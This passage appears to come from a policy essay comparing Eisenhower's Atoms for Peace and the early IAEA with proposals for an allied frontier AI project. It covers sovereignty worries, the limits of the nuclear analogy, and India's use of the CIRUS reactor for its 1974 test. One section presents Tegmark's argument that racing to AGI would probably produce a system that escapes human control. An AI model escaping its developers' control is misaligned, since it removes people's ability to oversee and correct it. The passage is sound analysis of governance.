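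Early predictions about proliferation also proved too gloomy. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. He was generalizing from about three countries. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024) notes that dozens of countries have since had the means to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

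Some scholars go further and doubt that civilian help is especially dangerous. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) makes this case, but it counts only programmes to generate electricity, which leaves open Fuhrmann's point about training and research reactors. Hymans thinks cooperation can even set a weapons programme back, because it makes scientists more independent and helps them leave for jobs in richer countries.

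### Access that the supplier can withdraw

Many critics on the recipients' side have the opposite complaint, that the supplier keeps too much control. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, published in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Zeeshan Ahmad (2026) argues that the United States used Atoms for Peace to decide who could have nuclear knowledge and whom to cut off. After decades of American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme, Ahmad concludes that the expertise was only "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". Ahmad misdates Eisenhower's speech to April 1953, eight months too early, but the argument does not depend on the date.

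Ahmad thinks Washington now offers AI on the same terms. A country may build what American officials call a sovereign AI ecosystem if it uses American chips, models and rules. In 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier models that universities and companies were already using. Washington restored access within weeks, but Ahmad argues that the damage remains, because nobody can plan a university or a health system around rules that one official memo can change. The supplier does not have to make a threat, because "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage", as an article in Just Security puts it.

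Ahmad takes the phrase "sovereignty gap" from Chavez's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), which takes a milder position. Ahmad argues that Washington is deliberately engineering dependence and calling it sovereignty. Chavez thinks any American administration would face some gap between what it offers and what partners want, and that the present offer may be entirely sufficient for some countries. The offer gives a partner control over how it configures and uses an AI system, but the underlying advanced chips, frontier models and cloud services still come from the United States or remain under its control. When Chavez wrote in February 2026, the White House had not guaranteed uninterrupted access, or a right to keep operating if the relationship with the vendor ended or American policy changed.

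Governments are already hedging against this. Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects across about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 across more than 50 countries by January 2026. This weakens the premise that a country with access to the benefits will feel less need for a programme of its own. If dependence worries a government enough, the offer will push it towards building one. But few of these projects are likely to reach the frontier soon, since Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports a large gap between countries' ambitious strategies and what they can operate.

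The American government answers that the buyer will own the system. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling governments that they could have infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". That covers where the machines are and who sets the local rules, but not who supplies the next generation of chips and models, which is the source of most of the leverage.

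A stronger reply from defenders of an allied project is that most countries will depend on foreign AI with or without one. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, doubts that countries that want some independence have the capacity to achieve it. An agreement could at least put rules on the supplier. O'Keefe suggests that members may want formal procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Chavez proposes clearer terms on when Washington may suspend service, and practical rights to leave and take one's systems elsewhere. He also thinks partners gain leverage if they produce part of the supply chain themselves, though not every country can. Some governments evidently find the current terms good enough. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune notes that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours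 of each other in January 2026.

However, no supplier could give a complete guarantee without giving up its penalty for breaking the rules. A treaty could still limit the grounds for withdrawal and let someone other than the supplier judge whether a breach had occurred. Forethought's draft treaty might instead leave that judgment to the United States, the supplier, given how many of the votes it could hold.

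### AI has no enriched uranium

Other critics reject Atoms for Peace as a starting point. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) was an early example of this objection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that the differences between the technologies matter more than the similarities, because tens of firms and countries are developing AI. The most developed version of the objection is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

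Its most relevant argument is that AI's inputs are harder to control than nuclear material. The few countries that can make plutonium or enriched uranium can refuse to sell them. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only as long as outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI. A handful of firms dominate their production, but the article cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China and says Chinese companies could in time replicate the technology. Better algorithms can also raise performance without more chips, and a trained model is software, which people can copy indefinitely.

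AI Frontiers also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas AI's usefulness rises with its performance. Because of this, and because AI has uses across the whole economy, a slightly older model may do most of what a business, a criminal or an army wants. If freely available models are good enough for those purposes, a group that controls only the most advanced models will control little. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better examples to follow.

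The article makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which it says might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. But Amodei and Forethought have something close to this in mind, so the point about gradual value is a stronger objection to a plan to control today's models than to theirs. The points about chips and copying apply to both.

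Hatz and a co-author raise related difficulties in their study of Eisenhower's programme, *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. A bargain that trades benefits for restraint needs a line between what a country may have and what it must give up, and AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" level. Nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe, either. The series also warns that chip restrictions could deepen geopolitical divisions and provoke the arms race they are meant to prevent. As one alternative, it suggests "if-then commitments", under which developers carry on unless an evaluation shows that a model has reached a dangerous capability that everyone agreed on beforehand. The line would then depend on what a model can do, and countries outside the allied group could accept it too.

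The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, thinks such comparisons make the nuclear line look clearer than it was. Most proliferation crises, she writes, were disputes about where the line lay. Governments set their thresholds through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on even when better ones existed. This history is a good reason not to give up on a line for AI just because nobody has drawn one yet. Still, a test of an AI model may miss an ability that somebody discovers a month later, whereas nuclear negotiators could measure the share of U-235 in a sample.

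*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the most systematic answer to the whole objection. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "Atoms for Peace", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only wanted to extend existing law to particular uses such as autonomous weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

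Many of these works list the same differences that AI Frontiers does. Hatz's central finding is that these writers use nuclear history in ways that do not require the technologies to be closely alike. Some borrow concepts. For example, one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. Under this proposal, rival states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Others draw warnings, such as from the Soviet spies who got through the wartime bomb project's security. Past radical plans such as Baruch's also make it easier to discuss ambitious plans now.

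This is a convincing defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of copying nuclear policies. Hatz herself says that transferring a policy directly would require the two cases to be closely similar, and O'Keefe and Belfield want to transfer some policies. Her selection also favours the analogy, because a writer who thinks it useless is unlikely to study a nuclear case at length and base recommendations on it. The review can therefore show how people use the comparison, but not how many scholars accept it.

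O'Keefe concedes that the comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is imperfect, mainly because chips have far more harmless uses. He also notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. His plan can still work despite both problems if governments can control the chips. Vermeer similarly thinks a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is very dangerous, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. He sees limited use for the nuclear model if AI does not depend on such assets, and he warns that a monopoly over frontier AI may prove as unrealistic as the American nuclear monopoly did.

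### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark has a more basic objection, which would stand even if the coalition could keep control of its chips and keep its promises. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues against the entente strategy and quotes the passage in which Amodei compares the strategy to Atoms for Peace. Tegmark is alarmed by the phrase "scaling quickly" in that passage, which he reads as racing to build AGI.

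If the democracies race, Tegmark argues, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Developers are also closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first will probably build something that escapes their control. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, and the coalition would then have no benefits to share.

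Most of this depends on the claim about control. Tegmark has led research on AI safety since 2017 and thinks a solution is highly unlikely to come in time. He argues that companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, rather than not to want harmful things. The first systems to reach AGI will probably combine such models with memory, software tools and other components, and he considers research on controlling such systems extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.

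Tegmark proposes that countries develop at full speed what he calls "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, but hold back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. He wants numerical guarantees like those regulators require for nuclear reactors. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. He describes this as the two powers "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world", so Ahmad would probably object to his plan too.

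The defenders can answer that losing control is not the only disaster to avoid. One reader who commented on Tegmark's essay thought the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less permanent authoritarian rule. For somebody who thinks the two equally bad, racing makes sense if it reduces the chance of permanent dictatorship by more than it increases the chance of losing control. If racing cut the first from 40 to 20 per cent and raised the second from 5 to 15 per cent, it would be the better choice, but it would be a much worse one if it raised the second to 50 per cent. Tegmark and Amodei could both accept this reasoning and still disagree completely, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the numbers.

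An allied project also does not have to race. O'Keefe's first commitment is safety regulation, and Forethought wants a monopoly so that the project can slow down at a dangerous moment. Tegmark's argument is therefore much stronger against Amodei's version than against theirs. But their versions would still need a comfortable lead, and any rival they shut out would have every reason to catch up. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. O'Keefe accepts that if China builds an independent chip industry, its absence would seriously weaken his framework. Tegmark's alternative has a similar weakness, since it relies on China deciding for its own reasons to hold back AGI.

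### Where the disagreements are factual

Nuclear history cannot settle whether people will be able to control AGI. Most of the other disagreements depend on questions that one can check against the nuclear record or against AI as it now is:

- Did Atoms for Peace win the United States lasting influence, and did it produce institutions that would not otherwise have existed?
- How much did the Indian and Pakistani weapons programmes take from civilian help, and what could they have obtained elsewhere?
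- Did countries that received help become more likely to want nuclear weapons, or did the countries that already wanted them seek more help?
- Could suppliers keep control of nuclear fuel after they had delivered it?
- Did developing countries receive the electricity, medicine and science that the programme promised?
- Can a coalition share useful AI and still keep back the dangerous part?
- Can a small group hold on to its lead and its terms when other countries offer AI too?

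## Did the programme win influence and lasting institutions?

Officials in Washington reported to the National Security Council on Atoms for Peace about once a year. Their reports are the best record of what the government thought it was gaining from its reactors and training courses, although the officials were assessing their own work.

### What the officials counted

The State Department and AEC reported that by February 1957 American manufacturers had orders for about 15 research reactors abroad, and the reactor school at Argonne had graduated 116 foreign students from 34 countries. Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, forwarded two later reports by the same agencies. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* covers the months to June 1958, and his 1959 memorandum covers the following year. Seventeen American research reactors were running abroad by June 1959, and 16 more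 were under construction. More than a thousand foreigners had taken AEC courses. The officials expected few new agreements because most interested countries already had one.

Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of U-235 for use abroad, but by mid-1959 other countries had received only 286 kilograms, or 1.4 per cent of that amount.

These figures show that many governments wanted what the United States was offering, but they are weak evidence that the programme led governments to do things they would not otherwise have done. The reports contain few clear cases of such influence. Perhaps the best is Japan, which announced in 1958 that it would let the IAEA take over inspections under its agreement with the United States, a step Washington hoped other countries would also take. India, by contrast, accepted American heavy water for a reactor and then led the opposition to safeguards at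 the IAEA.

The evidence on foreign opinion is thin too. The 1957 report cites a trade publication's poll of 102 people in eleven countries, in which 75 per cent named the United States as the leader in peaceful atomic energy. Only 52 per cent named it as the leader in nuclear electricity, against 40 per cent for Britain. The officials noted that foreign audiences had become more sceptical of announcements and wanted to see actual projects. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, attached a dissent. He thought progress on power reactors was too slow to keep the American lead, and he wanted the government to build several large ones itself.

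The officials treated Soviet imitation of the programme as a sign of success, but it also meant that the United States was no longer the only country offering nuclear help. By 1959 the Soviet Union had helped Egypt and Yugoslavia with reactors and had offered assistance to at least 14 other countries outside its bloc.

The officials admitted that the programme had failed on disarmament. They thought its most significant achievement might be persuading governments that peaceful nuclear work needed international control, and taking the first steps towards providing it.

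### Why the Soviet Union refused and then joined

According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, drafted for the 1956 conference on the agency's statute, the Soviet government agreed in January 1954 to discuss Eisenhower's proposal, but only if every second meeting dealt with a ban on using nuclear weapons. The United States would not accept a ban that rested on promises alone. It argued that an aggressor might attack in the hope that the ban would delay a nuclear response.

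On 27 April the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave Dulles a memorandum with stronger arguments. Molotov argued that the contributions to the pool would be too small to reduce anyone's arsenal, and that the plan left every country free to use the weapons it had. He also repeated the Soviet point about plutonium from power reactors, which Dulles doubted. Gerard Smith, an American official quoted in Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. The best answer the Americans could give was that "ways could be found" to stop the material from spreading.

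The United States then lowered its aims. It told Moscow that the agency was not meant to control weapons, and that Washington would set it up with or without the Soviet Union. By early 1955 the United States was drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other uranium producers: Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Since a pool made little sense without Soviet material, the Americans began to describe the agency as a clearing house that would match requests with suppliers.

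Soviet leaders could no longer prevent an agency by staying away, only leave it to the Americans. In November 1954 they dropped their demand for a prior ban, and on 18 July 1955 they agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material. The historian David Holloway, in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that they wanted to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and to keep the United States from dominating peaceful nuclear work. The change of leadership probably also helped. Fischer thinks the agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

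This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants allies to start an AI project and a rival to join later, but the Soviet Union gave up very little. IAEA members only had to pay their share of the costs and, if they took help from the agency, admit inspectors. Forethought would ask a new member to stop training frontier models outside the joint project, which is a far larger concession.

### The argument over inspection

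The drafting group grew to twelve in February 1956, when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined. The United States proposed safeguards modelled on those in its own agreements. Under these, the agency could examine a reactor's design, demand records and send inspectors with access at all times to all relevant places and data. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, expected that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada would probably never ask the agency for help. The countries with the most dangerous material would therefore not be inspected.

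India objected most strongly. Its main spokesman was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme, and he attacked three parts of the draft:

- **Natural uranium.** A country with its own deposits could use them freely, while one that imported uranium through the agency would have to accept inspectors.
- **Later generations of material.** Safeguards would follow the plutonium made from supplied fuel, and then whatever a country made with that plutonium. A country that accepted help once might never be free of inspection.
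- **Custody of plutonium.** The agency could require countries to deposit plutonium with it. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's future board, dominate the countries it helped.

Several developing countries compared the clauses to colonialism. France also opposed safeguards on natural uranium. The Soviet Union supported India, although in October 1955 it had asked for an agency with a staff of inspectors.

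The objection about unequal treatment was fair, and the final statute did not remove the inequality. On plutonium the Americans had the better case, because a country with a large separated stock has already done much of the work of making a bomb. French and Swiss delegates found a compromise. A country could keep the plutonium it needed for research or for reactors it already had or was building, under continued inspection, and would deposit the rest with the agency. India also secured wording that limited the agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates, and in October 1956 the delegates approved the statute unanimously. *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* considers the talks' success the most significant thing about them, which is a reasonable judgement given the subject and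 the date.

The inspections began slowly. By mid-1958 American teams had visited the six American reactors then in use abroad and had met no difficulties. A year later the officials thought that occasional visits and audits would be enough for the plants due to open soon. They wanted to start with simple cases and write stricter procedures later, partly because governments would find that easier to accept. The IAEA's board did not formally discuss safeguards until June 1959, when India's governor led the opposition and the board put off a decision. It adopted its first safeguards system in 1961, for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, far less than a large power station produces.

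The agency also had very little to inspect. Its right to send inspectors depended mostly on countries getting uranium or equipment through it, and they could get both directly from the United States. American law barred the AEC from offering the agency better terms than American companies received, so the agency could not undercut the bilateral agreements. Many members of Congress also preferred to deal directly with other countries, because they could then choose who received American material. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that when the agency opened in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it was likely to begin soon.

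Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, ask what AI governance could learn from an agency that both promotes a technology and controls it. One lesson from the early IAEA is that benefits give an agency leverage only if countries cannot easily get them elsewhere. An international AI agency would also lack this leverage if governments could buy the same models directly from the companies.

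### From the offer to the treaty

The IAEA became important as an inspectorate largely through bilateral agreements and, later, the NPT. The bilateral agreements had drawn business away from the agency, but in the 1960s countries that had signed them began asking it to take over their safeguards. After 1970 most new inspections came from the NPT.

A minor amendment to the statute made this possible. At the 1956 conference Thailand proposed, apparently at American prompting, that the agency be allowed to inspect any of a country's nuclear activities if that country asked. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. Under the NPT, every member without nuclear weapons accepts inspections, even of material it produced without outside help.

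Eisenhower's offer survives most clearly in Article IV of the treaty. The article recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The IAEA's statute uses almost the same phrase.

Yet the first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty, in 1965, contained no article on peaceful uses. Countries without nuclear weapons, notably Mexico, pressed for one. By then many of them had research reactors and trained staff, and they did not want to lose access to the technology by signing. Atoms for Peace had helped to create the interest that the resulting Article IV protects. Article IV also allowed members of the NPT to claim cooperation as a right, whereas in 1955 the United States could decide whom to help.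 The treaty did not, however, oblige any particular supplier to make any particular sale.

The idea of trading access for restraint is older than both. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces it to November 1945, when the United States, Britain and Canada offered to exchange basic scientific literature once acceptable safeguards existed. In October 1946 an American delegate at the UN proposed that the allies control so much of the world's uranium that outsiders "must pay the price of admission", which Fischer takes to mean giving up nuclear weapons. The three countries did set up a joint agency to buy uranium, and for several years it bought almost all that was mined outside the Soviet bloc. This attempt to control supply is much closer to the AI proposals that rely on chips than anything in Eisenhower's speech is. The allies' control did not last, because prospectors found more uranium,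 and by 1959 there was a world surplus.

The NPT's inspections also had a forerunner. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspecting national nuclear programmes much as the treaty later did, except that its plan covered the United States and the Soviet Union too. The Western powers rejected the plan as inadequate.

The 1968 treaty was new because it combined these elements and because most countries eventually signed it. Atoms for Peace contributed a working agency, some experience of inspection and a group of countries with something to lose. The main motive, which Atoms for Peace did not supply, was both superpowers' wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

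### Reactors for Europe

The commercial gains are easier to trace. The United States was developing light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, while Britain and France were building gas-cooled ones. As with research reactors, only the American type needed enriched fuel, which in the 1950s came mostly from the United States.

The largest deal was with Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed in January 1958. The two sides planned to install a million kilowatts of American-type reactors in Europe by 1963. The plants would cost up to $350 million, of which the United States would lend up to $135 million. The United States would also sell Euratom 30,000 kilograms of U-235 over twenty years, guarantee the cost and working life of the fuel for ten years, and put about $50 million into joint research over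 the first five. American industry stood to learn a good deal from building the plants. Officials thought that nuclear power would become competitive only after companies had built several generations of the same type of plant. Because electricity cost more in Europe, utilities there would pay for some of the middle generations, which would save the US government money.

Euratom also received better terms on inspection. Its own staff would inspect its reactors, while the United States could check that the system worked and end the programme if it did not. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's director general, thought his agency should do the inspections. The State Department and the AEC answered that IAEA inspection was politically impossible for now, and that Europe's NATO ties to the United States justified an exception. They expected other countries to complain. An AI coalition would also be tempted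 to let its closest partners inspect themselves while it inspected everyone else.

The joint programme fell well short of its target. Coal was piling up in Europe and companies were finding new oil and gas, so utilities were no longer in a hurry to build nuclear power stations. They eventually built three under the programme.

Even so, American companies were winning orders. In Italy one of them won a contract for a large reactor against British, French and Canadian competition. Britain sold two large reactors in the same year, to Italy and Japan, but complained that American credit and guarantees put it at an unfair disadvantage. American officials thought Britain was also held back by a less promising reactor. In 1969 France dropped its own gas-cooled design and switched to light-water reactors. These now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors, although many are Russian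 or Chinese designs.

Some of this success would have come without Atoms for Peace. The US Navy had already paid to develop a pressurised-water reactor for submarines, and the weapons programme had paid for the enrichment plants. But no utility would buy a reactor it could not fuel, so the United States had to be willing to export enriched uranium. In 1956 it made the offer more attractive by cutting the price of the 20 per cent grade from $25 to about $16 per gram of U-235. According to the 1958 report, these policies on supply and price made foreign planners more favourable to American designs. The commercial gain therefore depended on sharing, though much more on fuel contracts than on libraries and exhibitions.

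### The propaganda reading

Several historians doubt that sharing was the main purpose. Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), treats Atoms for Peace as a campaign to calm public fear of nuclear weapons while the United States came to rely on them more. Ira Chernus, in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (2002), reads the 1953 speech as a Cold War move rather than a serious step towards disarmament. John Krige, in a 2006 article in *Osiris*, argues that the scientific openness of the Geneva conference served American leadership and helped the United States learn what Soviet scientists were doing.

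The government's own documents support much of this. The State Department's history of the negotiations lists the purposes the speech served, the first of which was helping to counter Soviet propaganda for a ban on nuclear weapons. In 1957 officials reported that the programme had made American nuclear testing more acceptable abroad. They conceded that nobody could measure this effect but called it substantial.

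The government also described the agency differently to different audiences. In May 1954 it told Molotov that the agency was not a measure for controlling weapons. In September 1956 Strauss told the conference on the statute that the agency would divert "important amounts of fissionable material from atomic bomb arsenals". The United States had about 1,170 warheads in 1953 and about 22,200 in 1961, by the Defense Department's declassified count. Eisenhower promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of U-235, enough for about 200 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each, and the Soviet Union offered enough for two.

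However, the arsenal would almost certainly have grown without Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower had approved a defence policy that relied heavily on nuclear weapons in October 1953, several weeks before the speech. The programme may have reduced the diplomatic damage from the build-up. The officials' mixed motives are also weak evidence about the programme's results, since the officials who wanted favourable headlines also wrote inspection clauses that lasted for decades.

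### What would have come anyway

Nuclear technology was already spreading before the speech. Norway and the Netherlands, which had not taken part in the wartime bomb project, opened a joint reactor in 1951. Canada had a large research reactor, and Britain and the Soviet Union were starting work on their first power stations. Fischer notes that American companies were beginning to fear losing markets to the British and the Canadians. In 1956 the AEC's John Hall considered whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace because of the danger of proliferation. He decided against it, mainly because he thought other suppliers would take over and might care less about diversion.

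If Hall was right, most of the countries that bought American research reactors could have got them elsewhere, perhaps a few years later. The programme also contributed little to two of the government's six aims. Western Europe's cohesion rested mainly on NATO and economic integration. The search for secure uranium supplies ended in a glut, which made it harder to persuade sellers to insist on safeguards.

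Inspection is the gain that most clearly depended on the American offer. The Soviet Union asked its customers to promise peaceful use but did not send inspectors, and France would not commit to safeguards on its exports. If these two had set the terms of trade, far fewer reactors would have come with any inspection. The United States could require inspections because it had the fuel and technology that most buyers preferred, and it acted before it lost its advantage in uranium.

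The terms bound only governments that accepted them. India never signed the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device.

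## What India's weapons programme took from civilian help

India exploded its first nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had given India as aid, and the reactor used heavy water bought from the United States. India had promised both governments to use these supplies only for peaceful purposes, and after the test it insisted that it had kept its word. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use. The case counts against the view that a supplier can share the benefits of a technology and keep back the dangerous part.

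### A Canadian reactor and American heavy water

Canada provided the reactor under the Colombo Plan, which began as a Commonwealth aid scheme for South and South-East Asia. The two governments signed the agreement on 28 April 1956. According to *CIRUS Reactor*, an archive's summary of the terms, Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation. India provided the site, the facilities, and local labour and materials. Canada also agreed to train Indian staff and to send experts during construction and early operation. The fuel could come from either country. India agreed to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

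The reactor was the same type as Canada's NRX and produced 40 megawatts of heat. It became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor with US heavy water. It needed about 19 tonnes of heavy water to start, and India did not yet make any.

The Atomic Energy Commission had already agreed to sell India 10 short tons of heavy water when John Hall, one of its officials, recommended selling 11 more. The commissioners approved the addition on condition that India use the heavy water in its research reactor programme and keep it within its own jurisdiction (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). At the commission's price of $28 a pound, the full 21 short tons (19 tonnes) came to just under $1.2 million. The commissioners determined that the sale was in the interest of national security, and they planned a press release about it with the Indian and Canadian embassies.

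Neither supplier arranged many checks on how India used its help. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) calls the safeguards on the reactor lax and those on the heavy water weak. Heavy water is neither a reactor nor fissionable material, so it could be sold under an ordinary contract rather than an agreement for cooperation. Sweden was treated similarly. When it wanted 26 tonnes, Atomic Energy Commission staff first insisted on an agreement with safeguards, then dropped the demand. The IAEA could not safeguard CIRUS when the reactor started up in 1960, because the agency had no safeguards system until 1961.

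### How much plutonium CIRUS made

Heavy water slows neutrons but absorbs very few, which leaves enough to keep natural uranium reacting and to make plutonium. India had its own uranium, so with a heavy-water reactor it did not have to buy enriched fuel and accept the safeguards that came with it.

Plutonium is better for weapons when the fuel has spent less time in the reactor. Over time, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes, which can set off the chain reaction in a bomb too early. A weapons programme therefore wants to take fuel out early, while a power company wants to leave it in to get more heat from it. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (Rajaraman, 2008) assumes that CIRUS fuel came out after producing about 1,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton (a megawatt-day is the heat a one-megawatt reactor gives off in a day), compared with an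 average of about 7,000 in India's power reactors.

The Hindu reports that in May 1964 the US State Department's intelligence bureau noted that India was changing the reactor's fuel every six months. That interval was quite short for normal research but the best one for making weapons-grade plutonium. The bureau also said it had no evidence of a weapons programme. Both observations may well have been right, since India could collect suitable plutonium for years before deciding what to do with it.

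India has never published its production figures, so outsiders estimate them from the heat. Albright, Berkhout and Walker (1997), in *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996*, assume that a reactor run in this way makes 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium per megawatt-day. They then multiply the reactor's power by the days in a year and by the share of full output it achieved:

- At 50 per cent, 40 × 365 × 0.5 × 0.9 gives 6,570 grams, or about 6.6 kilograms a year.
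- At 80 per cent, 40 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 gives 10,512 grams, or about 10.5 kilograms a year.

This is roughly one bomb a year by the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. Albright and his co-authors think an Indian weapon would need only about 5 kilograms, which would make it one or two bombs a year.

The estimate depends heavily on how well CIRUS ran. Albright and colleagues assume that it made little plutonium in its first three years and then operated continuously from 1964 at 50 to 70 per cent of capacity. That would have produced about 65 to 95 kilograms in the ten years before the test. In June 1974, Canadian officials told the US embassy in Ottawa that India should have 50 to 100 kilograms from the reactor, according to the embassy's cable to the State Department (1974). The official who made that estimate privately thought the true figure was near the top of the range or above it.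 The device took about 10 kilograms, so CIRUS had supplied several times what India needed for one test.

### Extracting it

In 1964 India opened a plant at Trombay, on the same site as the reactor, to separate plutonium from the used fuel. Foreign inspectors had no right to track the material through it. Rajaraman puts the plant's capacity at 30 tons of fuel a year. CIRUS, running at 70 per cent, would have discharged about 10 tons a year, which the plant could process in about four months. According to the CIA documents in Richelson (2006), *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, by November 1964 India was also building a plant to turn the separated plutonium into metal, which weapons require. The agency thought India could have that plant running within a year if it hurried.

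The plutonium also had civilian uses. Some of it went into Purnima, a small research reactor, and about 50 kilograms eventually went into the first core of an experimental breeder reactor, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses. An inspector at Trombay would have had trouble telling a weapons programme from an ambitious energy programme because, up to this point, both needed the same plants.

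India's plutonium chemistry drew partly on Atoms for Peace. The United States proposed the 1955 Geneva conference, where France disclosed its method of extracting plutonium. Bhabha, the head of India's programme, presided over the conference. NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024) says that Washington also encouraged India in reprocessing technology. India did not have to discover the extraction process, but it still had the difficult task of building and running a plant that handled intensely radioactive fuel by remote control.

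The training's contribution is harder to judge. Canada taught Indians to run CIRUS, and American schools such as Argonne also took Indian students. None of these courses taught weapon design, but they helped India keep the plants running after the foreign experts left. The programme's leaders had learned their physics earlier and elsewhere. Bhabha, for example, received his doctorate from Cambridge in 1935. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022) describes a strong scientific community in British India, many of whose members had trained at Cambridge, Oxford, Edinburgh, Paris or Göttingen. American courses added engineers and operators to this existing community.

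### What counted as peaceful

The final heavy water contract, dated 16 March 1960, restricted the water to use in India "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". It did not mention explosives, which mattered because the United States was itself promoting peaceful nuclear explosions. Its Project Plowshare studied them for digging canals and harbours and for releasing natural gas, and the NPT promised its members a share in any benefits. Sarkar calls the resulting gap in the rules "the Plowshare loophole".

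By 1970 American officials suspected that India might use plutonium from CIRUS in a nuclear explosive it called peaceful. In a cable to the embassy in New Delhi that September, the State Department (1970) argued that nobody could distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon. The United States would therefore regard any Indian explosion that used CIRUS plutonium as a breach of the contract, whatever India's purpose. The department also asked the embassy whether the Indians realised, ten years after the sale, that this was the American position. The United States formally gave India this interpretation in an aide-memoire, a diplomatic note, on 16 November 1970. By then CIRUS had probably made between 45 and 65 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least five bombs.

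Documents in the National Security Archive's *Canada "Unsettled" by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing "Nuclear Device"* show that India rejected the American reading and claimed the right to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives. The Americans had the better technical argument, because a device that can excavate a harbour can also be used as a weapon. But India had a reasonable legal argument, because the contract it signed did not prohibit explosives and the supplier was adding that restriction after delivery. An AI agreement that allowed only "civilian" use would invite the same dispute unless its members defined "civilian" before they shipped anything.

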